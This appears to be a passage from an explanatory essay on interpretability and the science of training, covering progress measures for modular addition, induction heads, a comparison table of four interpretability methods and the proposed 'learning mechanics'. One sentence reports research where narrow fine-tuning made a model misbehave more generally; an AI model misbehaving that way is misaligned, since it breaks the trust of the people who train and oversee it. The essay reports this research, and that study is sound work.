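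They then tested the explanation by varying only the learning rate of the output weights in models with 31 million parameters. With a higher rate, the output weights developed earlier and the models' outputs began to reflect their hidden representations sooner, as predicted. The final losses differed by at most 0.06. They ran each setting only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, someone comparing these models early in training could have mistaken a faster output layer for better learning. The boundaries of the hidden units would not have revealed the mistake, because the cause was in the output weights.

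The best-known precedent is from 2023, when Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo p. It combines waves in the two inputs, a and b, with identities such as

cos(ωa + ωb) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb.

It can then score each possible answer c by cos(ω(a + b − c)), where ω = 2π/p. This score reaches 1 only at the correct remainder, which is c = 2 for 3 + 4 modulo 5.

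Because Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could measure how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. These measurements, which they called progress measures, showed that the mechanism formed gradually before the sudden jump in accuracy on new examples (grokking). The jump came when the mechanism was complete and training removed the parts of the network that had memorised the training examples.

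Local complexity can also help predict grokking, and measuring it doesn't require understanding the finished network. The progress measures show what the network is learning, but Nanda and colleagues could define them only after they had worked out what the trained network had learned. Barez and colleagues add that no one has shown that the numerical findings from such small tasks carry over to the training of large language models.

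The strongest evidence that an internal change produces an ability comes from altering whether or when that change occurs. Induction heads are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. After "A B C A B", they predict "C". They appear during a short period of training, just as the model becomes much better at using earlier text. Catherine Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads. One-layer models then showed the same improvement, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models showed it earlier.

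### Four methods and three tests

The last column of the table gives the largest network in the studies discussed so far, which may not be the largest anyone has tried.

| Method | Reading a unit | Monitoring training | Predicting or changing behaviour | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel matrices | No. They show which examples a layer treats as similar | Yes, if labels are available | Predicted which frozen module would suit a new task | ResNet-152 |
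| Unit boundaries | Only in very small networks such as XOR | Yes, in detail for shallow networks and through local complexity for deep ones | Predicted drops in the loss in one idealised shallow case | ResNet-18 on ImageNet; GPT-2 for clusters of regions |
| Linear probes | No. They show whether a layer contains a chosen property | Yes. They located a useless half of a network and information missing from the outputs | Weak unless combined with an intervention | Pythia-6.9B |
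| Learned features | Often, though labels can be too broad or too narrow | Yes, with a crosscoder | Removing or adding some features changes outputs as expected | GPT-4 at one checkpoint; across checkpoints, about 1 billion parameters for hidden representations and OLMo-2-7B for output weights |

Learned features do best at reading, but the sizes in the last column make them look more mature than they are. Training a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4, a 2023 model, showed that the method could run at that scale, but not that people could understand GPT-4's behaviour from the result. Barez and colleagues suggest that a probe or another method trained on labels may be more reliable for someone who already knows which concept to look for.

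Evidence is mixed on whether interpretability methods help predict a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe work in which features related to a model's persona predicted whether fine-tuning it on a narrow task would make it misbehave more generally. They also describe a test in which AI agents with tools for reading hidden representations predicted how a model would act under changed circumstances no better than agents that saw only transcripts of its behaviour. An internal description is useful for prediction only if it improves on predictions made from behaviour alone.

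### Physics and biology

No method in the table explains why training produces the features it does. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a separate science, which they call learning mechanics, should do this. It would predict measurable averages, such as how the loss changes during training, from the architecture, the data and the training rule. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the features and mechanisms inside trained networks, to biology. They compare the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology.

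Simon and colleagues point out that deep learning is unusually easy to measure. Researchers know the exact equations that govern training and can record every weight at every step, so the difficulty comes from complexity rather than missing information. They see progress in settings that people can solve exactly, in limits such as infinite width, and in simple laws that hold across many networks. Much of the work on hyperplanes in shallow networks fits this programme. For example, calculating when a small ReLU network's loss will drop is a problem in learning mechanics that researchers can solve without naming the units.

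Interpretability research and a theory of training would complement each other. Interpretability researchers assume that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time, and a theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. It could also explain how the mechanisms they find form during training. Interpretability, in turn, gives theorists concrete phenomena to explain. Induction heads and the waves in networks that do modular addition have already prompted mathematical work.

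Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, which conflicts with the hope that one geometric description could explain both training and meaning. Nobody can write a formula for "cat" in terms of pixels, so a theory made of such formulas can't be used to identify a cat detector when training produces one.

The proposal is a research programme, and most of its results are still to come. The most widely used solvable models are deep linear networks and kernel methods. There is no general theory yet of networks that are both deep and nonlinear. Simon and colleagues also list the formal definition of a feature as an open problem, so the two fields don't yet share a definition of what they would both study.
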